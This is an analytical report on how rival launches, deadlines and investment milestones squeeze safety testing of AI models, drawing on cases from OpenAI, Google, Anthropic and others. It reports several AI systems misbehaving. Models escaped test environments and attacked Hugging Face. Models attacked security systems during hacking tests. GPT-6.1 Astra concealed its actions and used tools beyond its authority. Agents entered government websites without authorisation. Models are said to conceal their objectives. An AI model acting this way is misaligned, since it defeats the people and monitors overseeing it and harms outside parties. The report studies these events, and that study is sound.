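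That last finding seems to contradict the claim that ignorance is safer. The difference is probably that Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can only exploit what they learn. Firms that watch each other over time can slow down together and notice if one of them speeds up. If so, openness between AI developers is more useful for keeping an agreement than in a race where nobody expects one.

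People also seem to behave roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game, though, and managers of real companies also have lawyers and reputations to consider.

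In Armstrong's model, a team picks a level of safety, whereas testing takes place after there is something to release. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies a closer decision, in which researchers have breakthroughs in private and choose how long to let the ideas mature before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but a rival may publish first and take the credit. Researchers can't know whether a rival has had a breakthrough, so they may publish early for fear of being beaten even when no rival has one.

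When a researcher who comes second gets nothing, waiting another week is worthwhile only if it raises the value of the work by a larger percentage than the chance of being beaten that week. If a week of testing would make a product 2% more valuable to its developer, and there is a 5% chance that a rival will launch and take the whole market, the developer does better to release now. A smaller penalty for coming second would make waiting more attractive. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that better researchers don't necessarily produce better work in such a race, because it depends on whether they are better at having ideas or at developing them.

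### A test in structural biology

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) extend this model by letting scientists choose which projects to start, and they test it on real data. They predict that scientists will rush the most important projects the most and do them worst, because those projects attract the most competitors.

Hill and Stein's data come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It suits the question because it has objective measures of each structure's quality, separate from the protein's importance. They took 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, and predicted how often other scientists would cite the work, using only facts known before the project began. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

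Scientists outside the publicly funded groups described below finished the more promising structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The promising projects were also over 60% more likely to involve two teams racing for the same structure, although only about one project in ten involved such a race.

Adjusting for the size and complexity of the molecules reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%, so the difficulty of working with important proteins probably doesn't explain most of it. The difference also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same senior scientist, so it doesn't come from careless scientists choosing important proteins.

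Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map a wide range of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of the groups' work fell much less on important proteins than other scientists' did, which suggests that the difficulty of those proteins doesn't explain the whole decline. Subtracting the groups' decline from other scientists' leaves a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, since the groups may compete a little too.

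A short project can still be careful if the time it saves comes from something other than checking. The groups finished their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists on average, and the quality was as good or better. They were faster partly because they often deposited a structure without waiting to write an article.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that a rival was unlikely. Those who imagined a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The group with a likely rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six kinds of checking, but 5% to 10% lower on the more demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. In a wider survey with 8,237 replies from several sciences, competition reduced planned checking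 in nearly every field.

Those numbers weaken the claim that people under pressure cut testing before anything else. The biologists expected to save about a third of their time while giving up very little checking. They may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, a problem that Hill and Stein acknowledge. But they may also have meant to drop other work first, which is easier for a scientist planning a project than for a developer who has already used 24 of 26 weeks.

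Later researchers closed about 75% of the gap in quality by improving the structures, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can usually correct a model much faster than a biologist can grow a new crystal, but they can't undo harm that happens before the correction or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A poor protein structure also rarely hurts anyone directly, so records of harm from drugs are more relevant to safety.

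### Time pressure in software work

*What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) concludes that time pressure usually lowers quality and raises productivity. In the 2019 review, nine of the papers that measured outcomes statistically found lower quality under time pressure and three found higher quality. Two of those three had results that chance could easily explain, and the third relied on a simple correlation. Nine papers found that at least moderate pressure made work faster, and two found that it slowed work.

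The review suggests that quality may fall because people spend less time on the work. If so, testers don't necessarily get worse at testing when they are rushed. In experiments on manual testing and on reviewing requirements, people under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour.

Mäntylä and Itkonen, who ran the testing experiment, calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort. With the same effort, they could find 71% more, though someone would have to sort out the duplicates. In the worked example, three times as many testers could make up for the four lost weeks if their work never overlapped. That is plausible for ordinary software, which a tester can start using at once, but less so for tests of AI models that depend on inventing a new method or waiting for a developer's fix.

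Other studies in the review suggest that time pressure does the most damage where people are least likely to notice it. At one telecommunications company, investigators named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of defects. The share was 70% for faults in how a function worked internally, but only 17% for functions that were missing or did the wrong thing. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, since a customer can easily see that a feature is missing. In interviews for another study, developers said they skipped code reviews, tests and documentation under pressure.

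However, a study of projects at one company did not find more defects in those with accelerated schedules. The company had well-developed procedures for controlling its work, which may have prevented managers from skipping checks.

### When deadlines help testing

People also have good reasons to set deadlines. Without them, a team may put off difficult work or keep adding features. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) notes the view that some time pressure helps people avoid procrastination and can improve productivity and quality. If the finished product would benefit people, a delay also makes them wait longer for it.

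Deadlines can even encourage safer decisions. In one experiment from the 2019 review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, and in another they were less likely to persist with a troubled project. However, the review also describes an internet start-up whose managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Fast decisions helped the company grow at first, but its decision-makers later ignored valid objections because they had come to value speed over quality.

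A developer that knows the date from the start can plan around its own delays by cutting features rather than testing time. Suppose the developer in the example knows that building usually takes 20% longer than planned. It can drop enough features at the beginning to plan for just under 17 weeks of building. With the usual overrun, building then ends in week 20 and the testers keep all six weeks.

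Knowing the date early also lets the developer begin testing before building ends and book outside experts in advance. If it did three weeks of the testing on earlier checkpoints, a four-week overrun would shorten testing by one week instead of four. Starting early would help less with tests of safeguards, which cannot begin as soon.

How managers handle the deadline also matters. Maruping and colleagues, cited in the 2019 review, found that moderate pressure helped software teams and heavy pressure hurt them. The harm disappeared when managers set interim milestones and coordinated the pace of work, though the study did not measure product quality separately. At a large software company, teams whose managers added periods with no assigned tasks met their release dates more reliably. Such a period could keep an overrun from cutting into testing time.

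Austin, who modelled the effect of deadlines on software quality, recommends ambitious deadlines with small penalties for missing them. This keeps the pressure to begin early and removes most of the reason to release an untested product. In the example, replacing the single loss of $100 million with a charge of $5 million a week would lower the threshold for waiting four more weeks from $2.6 billion to about $530 million.

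Deadlines are therefore easiest to defend when the developer knows the date early, can still reduce the scope and would lose little by being slightly late. Someone must also be able to check the testing, because otherwise a developer that meets its date by skipping tests looks the same as one that planned well. The case against deadlines is strongest when the date is set after the developer has made its plans and almost finished building, which can happen when a rival launches unexpectedly.

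## Rivals' launches and announced release dates

A developer that brings a launch forward to beat a rival has to shorten a plan already under way. Journalists and plaintiffs say that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in May 2024. Critics have also accused developers of meeting release dates by postponing work such as a safety report or better monitoring. But competition doesn't always force a company to release on schedule. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned a release date that was only weeks away because a model had done badly in safety tests.

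### GPT-4o and its week of tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference. That July the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The sources said that staff had fitted the tests into about a week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said.

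OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company had not cut corners on safety but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said they had been sufficient, though OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Both sides therefore agree that the timetable was tight but disagree about whether it made the tests worse.

Outside red teamers had worked with versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months, so citing only the week makes the testing sound shorter than it was. The people who spoke to the Post were describing OpenAI's own final tests under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it must do if it finds them. The red teamers' work doesn't answer the complaint about the final tests, because under the policy, OpenAI uses those tests to decide whether a release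 is acceptable.

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal published a more detailed account, again from unnamed sources. They said the safety staff had nine days, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. The staff judged the model safe enough on incomplete data, and a later analysis reportedly found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o does not support that claim. It rated persuasion through text as just inside the "medium" level, at which the policy allowed a release. The card was published 87 days after the launch, so outsiders could not use it to check the model in May.

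The Journal also reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference, a claim that later became part of several lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their lawyers allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, learned of Google's plans, moved the launch up from later in the year and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, with similar allegations about compressed testing.

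OpenAI answered the Raine suit that November. It denied causing the death, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Those arguments don't explain why OpenAI launched the model when it did. No court had by then ruled on the allegation about the launch date. Internal messages from spring 2024, which the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand before a trial, would be much better evidence than either side's account.

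Even if the lawyers prove that Altman moved the date, they would still have to connect that change to the harm. The rushed tests dealt with catastrophic risks, and more days of testing would have revealed little about how GPT-4o treated a distressed teenager over several months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. To find that weakness before the launch, staff would have had to test long conversations. A later date would have given them time for that, but they might have spent it on something else.

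OpenAI did delay one part of the GPT-4o launch, a new voice mode that it demonstrated at the May event. It had planned to give the voice mode to a small group of customers in late June but postponed this by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare its servers for the demand. OpenAI had already gained the publicity of launching before Google, so this delay hurt it much less than one in May would have.

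### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to users within days. It published a six-page model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days after the release, and a fuller technical report in June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, called the card "meager" and said it reflected a race to the bottom on safety and transparency as companies rushed models to market.

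Google said it had tested the model and that it publishes full documentation when a model leaves the experimental stage. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments on openness it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The company replied that it had kept its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5.

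The recorded dates of release and publication show only that the report was late. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that Google shortened the tests or chose the release date because of a rival. The case is still relevant to deadlines because calling the model "experimental" let Google release it to the public while postponing the paperwork for a full release. The label did not change the risks to users, and outsiders had no way to question the tests for the first three weeks.

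### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

A release date can also affect how safely a company conducts its tests. Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

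The emails are stronger evidence than the recollections about GPT-4o because the newspaper's reporters saw them, but the claim that OpenAI took no extra precautions comes from employees' testimony. A Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months and that, according to employees, the company either ignored the concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said that it recognised a need to move faster on security and had slowed some of its development.

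The employees wanted better supervision of powerful models during the tests; they did not complain that the tests were too short. The executives answered by citing the release date. Longer tests without that supervision would have given the models more time to escape. Testing time and safeguards during testing are therefore separate, and a deadline can reduce either.

It is harder to say whether the employees' advice would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards the company applied to customers' use of its models at the time would probably have stopped the Hugging Face incident, based on tests the company ran after it. If that is right, the agents in the evaluation were working without protection that OpenAI already had, which supports the employees' complaint. But the emails concerned monitoring in general, and the public doesn't know whether the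 measures the employees had in mind would have covered that evaluation.

The decision to press on may not have saved time. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a big one only on 28 August. If better monitoring would have prevented the attack, hurrying the tests delayed work on later models by at least two weeks.

The release date also can't explain all of OpenAI's security problems. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some employees were already worried about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to 凤凰网, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and longtime critic of the company, blamed careless training as well as poor security, and said other AI companies were not much better. A company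 with weak habits may neglect monitoring whether or not it has a launch to prepare. The executives' answer is direct evidence that the date influenced this decision, but it doesn't show that there would have been no problems without it.

### Policies that make allowance for rivals

Some developers' safety policies address competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are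 stronger, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

OpenAI reasons that a safeguard prevents less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model already explains how to carry out an attack, a criminal can switch to it when OpenAI's model refuses. The refusal then protects few people and may inconvenience many honest customers. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is expensive, less capable or likely to disappear from the market, because OpenAI's refusal would still stop some attacks.

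If every developer adopted the rule that its safeguards must be stronger than its rival's, two companies could not keep lowering their standards by citing each other. But the rule doesn't bind a developer that has no such policy, so one careless company could lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Even then, a rival's surprise launch would not help OpenAI meet a release date the following week, because the people who test OpenAI's models would first have to test the rival's system and establish that the safeguards were missing.

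Critics have objected that the framework leaves too much to OpenAI's discretion. In a 2025 paper, Coggins and colleagues argued that it guarantees no particular safeguard and lets the company's chief executive approve the release of very dangerous systems. The marginal-risk section is open to the same objection, because OpenAI would judge whether its own conditions were met. But the company must announce a change, so outsiders could at least challenge its reasons.

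Anthropic's policy had a similar provision, in a footnote, from October 2024. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's original policy had also committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026 the company went further with a revision that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of the strictest protection into the second group.

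Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He denied that the change was a U-turn. The company promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It also said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

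Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought the revision showed that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the public reports but worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that prompted anyone to raise an alarm.

Anthropic's argument resembles the racing models, in which a team that slows down alone may only help a less careful one win. The argument holds only if the rivals are in fact less careful and would go ahead regardless. It also omits a benefit of committing to stop, which is that rivals who can rely on the commitment have less reason to hurry. Under the new condition, a developer that thinks it is level with its rivals need not delay, and neither need they, even though the pressure to release early is greatest when the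 race is close.

Anthropic loosened its policy before it decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so a looser policy doesn't always lead to looser decisions. The revision still allows such restraint, but staff who want a delay now have a weaker written promise to cite and must rely more on persuading the leadership.

### OpenAI delays one model and cancels another

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra in 2026 are the best evidence that safety concerns can override a competitive launch date. In August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic at the time, and when it released Astra on 3 September, it said that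 the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

The company used the time to build and test protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Because these results compare two different models, they can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay. Outside evaluators gained little from the extra weeks, and Apollo had only three days with Astra.

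OpenAI also released Astra in stages, first to a limited group of businesses, and kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small number of testers. A staged release lets a company meet some of the demand for a launch date while postponing the riskiest uses. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work at first, as Anthropic had warned with Fable 5.

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits of its authority and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

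*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, says the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The improvement that customers would have paid for was closely connected to the fault, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work but will also be more likely to go around obstacles put there on purpose.

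Beaumont called the decision a delay, while other reporters called it a cancellation. OpenAI released its next Astra model to customers, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than if OpenAI had released one in the planned month, depending on when in that month it would have come out.

### Why the date gave way

OpenAI had less to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1 in September 2026 than by delaying GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had been on sale for only 25 days, and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Cancelling GPT-6.1 therefore meant giving up an improvement over GPT-6, but not OpenAI's place in the market. If its executives wanted GPT-4o to appear before Google's conference, as the Journal's sources said, even a two-day delay would have defeated the purpose. GPT-6.1's planned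 October launch had no comparable deadline. OpenAI had apparently not announced a release date either, so customers were not expecting the model on a particular day.

However, OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the day after the cancellation, and Gangwar thought the company might have announced GPT-6.1 there. If OpenAI wanted to present a new model at the conference, it had some reason to play down a bad result.

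The result was also easy to interpret because staff could compare GPT-6.1 with a model the company had tested weeks earlier and was already selling. The new model was worse in two respects that mattered for safety. With GPT-4o, according to the Journal, staff had incomplete data and no time to check it. A manager who receives an unclear result shortly before a launch can treat it as permission to go ahead. A clear decline from the previous model is harder to treat that way, particularly when researchers are objecting to the release.

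Public attention probably also contributed to the cancellation. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting on AI the next day. If a model known inside the company to be deceptive had then caused another incident, lawyers and politicians would have asked why OpenAI released it. The same circumstances gave the company a reason to publicise its caution. The cancellation could have been good publicity, although OpenAI gave up sales and a product for its conference.

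Rivals were also less of a threat than usual. Beaumont described the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up, and Altman was among those calling for it. A company that expects its competitors to slow down loses less by waiting. This fits the more recent models of racing between companies, in which those that watch each other can hold back together.

None of these explanations rules out a simpler one, that the people in charge thought the model was unsafe. Brockman had said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "safety has to become our top priority" at that level of capability, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Cancelling a nearly finished model is stronger evidence of concern about safety than a statement like that, because it means giving up a product. The decision was a response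 to events, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has a rule, or that it would do the same if a rival's launch were a day away.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people even debated the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. The comparison is fair about the duty not to release an unsafe product, but carmakers have to meet legal standards for brakes, while OpenAI set its own standard for GPT-6.1 and judged for itself that the model had missed it.

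OpenAI had also delayed a release in July 2025, even though a rival's launch gave it an immediate reason to hurry. Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to allow more safety tests, in the same week that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced its own open model, Kimi K2, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. A few more weeks of testing were much more valuable for an open-weight model because OpenAI could not recall it after release to fix faults that testers had missed.

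Known cases of both kinds are probably a small and uneven sample. Outsiders usually learn that a developer kept a date despite a worrying test only if an employee talks to a journalist or a court obtains the documents. If a developer quietly moves a date it never announced, there may be nothing to report. The public record therefore can't show how often launches override safety work. It does show that the same company has acted differently at different times, and that it waited when a delay would do it little harm, the test result was clear or a mistake would have been impossible to undo.

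## Investment tranches, stock listings and milestone payments

Investors often promise a company a large sum and pay it in instalments, called tranches, as the company meets agreed conditions. This limits their losses if the company does badly, but depending on the conditions, it can also make delays expensive and give the company a strong reason to hurry. SoftBank's and Amazon's investments in OpenAI are among the largest in the industry, and no published term of either makes payment depend on releasing a model or meeting a release date. However, one important condition in Amazon's agreement is secret.

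### Why a company short of cash cares more about the date

Investors may pay on a calendar date, after a corporate step such as a restructuring or a stock listing, or after a technical result. Large drug companies, for example, commonly pay smaller partners when a drug enters its next phase of trials. If a company misses the condition, the contract may let the investor pay less, pay nothing or renegotiate at a lower price. Investors often have reason to waive the condition, because their earlier investment would be worth little if the company ran out of money.

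Suppose two companies will each receive $30 million from investors when they release a product. Their testers ask for two more months, and the investors agree to wait without penalty. One company has $500 million in the bank, so the delay costs it about two months' interest on the payment, or $0.3 million at 6% a year. The other spends $3 million a month and has one month's cash left, so it must raise another $3 million to survive until the payment. If it can do that only by selling new shares at half their value, it must sell shares worth $6 million, and the delay costs its existing owners $3 million. If nobody buys the shares, the company closes before it gets paid.

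A company short of money needs a milestone payment more, and it also has less to lose if its product does harm. A court can't collect $1 billion in damages from a company worth $20 million, so most of that loss would fall on other people.

### SoftBank's conditions for OpenAI

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, including up to $10 billion from co-investors. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The larger payment depended on OpenAI changing its "economic waterfall", the rules by which it divides profits among its investors, by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. If OpenAI missed the date, the December payment would fall to $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could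 then look for other investors to make up some of the difference.

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 triggered SoftBank's payment of its remaining $22.5 billion. SoftBank paid on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI could have met this condition without releasing any model that year.

This deadline put more pressure on lawyers and public officials than on testers. Because a non-profit controlled OpenAI, the company had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. They let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI made several commitments, including to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a release. OpenAI needed their agreement to collect the full payment, so the deadline probably gave the attorneys general some bargaining power.

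In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three tranches, planned for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It made the July payment of $10 billion on time with borrowed money. The October payment could come earlier if OpenAI listed its shares, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Payments on calendar dates give a developer little reason to rush a release, because the money arrives on the same day whether or not the model is ready.

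### Amazon's secret milestone

Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI on the day of SoftBank's second agreement. It said it would pay $15 billion first and $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire found in regulatory filings that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if OpenAI gave notice that it had confidentially filed for a stock listing, or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event. The published version leaves out the definition of that event.

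Before Amazon and OpenAI signed their deal, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that the money could depend on an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can reason as well as people across a wide range of tasks. The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported that the companies were still negotiating those terms. Sam Altman then told CNBC that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the secret milestone was not AGI, but Altman's remark was about deals that end at AGI and does not rule out one that pays out at AGI.

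If the milestone was a technical achievement, it could have given OpenAI a reason to announce a result early, particularly as Amazon's commitment would expire at the end of 2028. The commitment would also end if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. The two were building software for running AI agents, which OpenAI expected to launch within a few months. The collaboration agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a late product would have let Amazon withdraw.

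Amazon has since paid the full amount. It did not say why, and OpenAI had not gone public, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon may have chosen to pay, or OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone. OpenAI could also have filed confidentially for a listing, which would have been enough because the agreement did not require a sale of shares.

| Payment | Trigger | Kind of trigger | What happened |
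|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, December 2025, up to $30 billion with co-investors | New profit-sharing rules, normally by the end of 2025 | Corporate step | SoftBank paid its $22.5 billion share |
| SoftBank, 2026, $30 billion | 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, or earlier for the last if OpenAI listed | Calendar date | SoftBank made the July payment on time |
| Amazon, 2026, $35 billion | A secret milestone, a filing for a listing, or Amazon's own choice | Unknown, corporate step or investor's decision | Amazon paid in full without giving a reason |

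### Anthropic's listing

A company preparing to list its shares has a more general reason to launch products, because investors will value it on its prospects. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026. It set no date for the offering, which it said would "depend on market conditions and other factors" (Anthropic, 2026).

In September, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock listing to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Some investors had begun to question Anthropic's lead among business customers. A week earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic released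 Claude Opus 5.5 the following week, but the report did not name the model under discussion, and no published evidence shows that the listing shortened its tests.

The listing date was fairly flexible. Anthropic had already postponed it, and its shares began trading on 19 November, after the US elections. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time. Anthropic also gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, despite its plans to list. It announced that decision on 7 April, The Next Web reported, less than two months before it submitted the draft.

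Companies must warn investors about risks to the business before listing their stock. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about 94 pages on these warnings. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure how well it had aligned them "may decline as a result". If so, a test of the same length would become less informative over time.

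Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported the company's warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) noted that the company did not say which model it had delayed or whether the launch date moved. If the launch date stayed the same, the delay could have left less time for testing before release.

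These warnings make delays somewhat easier to defend, because a shareholder who loses money when Anthropic holds back a model will find it harder to argue that the company hid the possibility. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic wrote that its assessments might lead it to delay releases, restrict access or withhold a model. The word "might" still leaves the decision to the company's leaders.

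Ordinary shareholders have little direct power to force a launch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors and that a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

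Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that before approving a launch, a board should have the finance chief calculate what a 90-day delay would do to cash, promises to customers and executives' pay. Anthropic could easily afford such a delay. It had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the delayed model would have added 10% to a quarter's revenue, the company would lose about $1.7 billion, little more than 1% of its cash.

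The effect on the share price could be much larger. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, which he considered disappointing, and that prediction markets lowered their estimate of its value by about 4%. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 4% fall would be $40 billion, more than twenty times the lost revenue in the example. Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, so it needs revenue to keep growing even though it isn't short of cash now. Under its safety policy, the chief executive is one of two people who decide whether its risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate. Sharma would require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

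### Uber's demonstration for its new chief executive

A company can create the same pressure internally when executives decide whether to keep funding a project. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Dara Khosrowshahi had considered closing Uber's self-driving unit after he became chief executive in August 2017. The unit hoped to start a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Khosrowshahi was due to visit Arizona in April, and local managers wanted to give him a ride without any mistakes. Internal documents called the visit "Milestone 1: Confidence".

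Uber's self-driving unit was struggling to meet its Arizona target of averaging 13 miles between interventions by the human operator. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles in California, though companies counted interventions differently.

In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded how the system behaved. Uber said the second person's job had been to collect data, not to keep the car safe. According to the newspaper, some employees disagreed and raised safety concerns. The change allowed the same staff to drive more test miles, but the person watching the road now worked alone on long, mostly uneventful trips.

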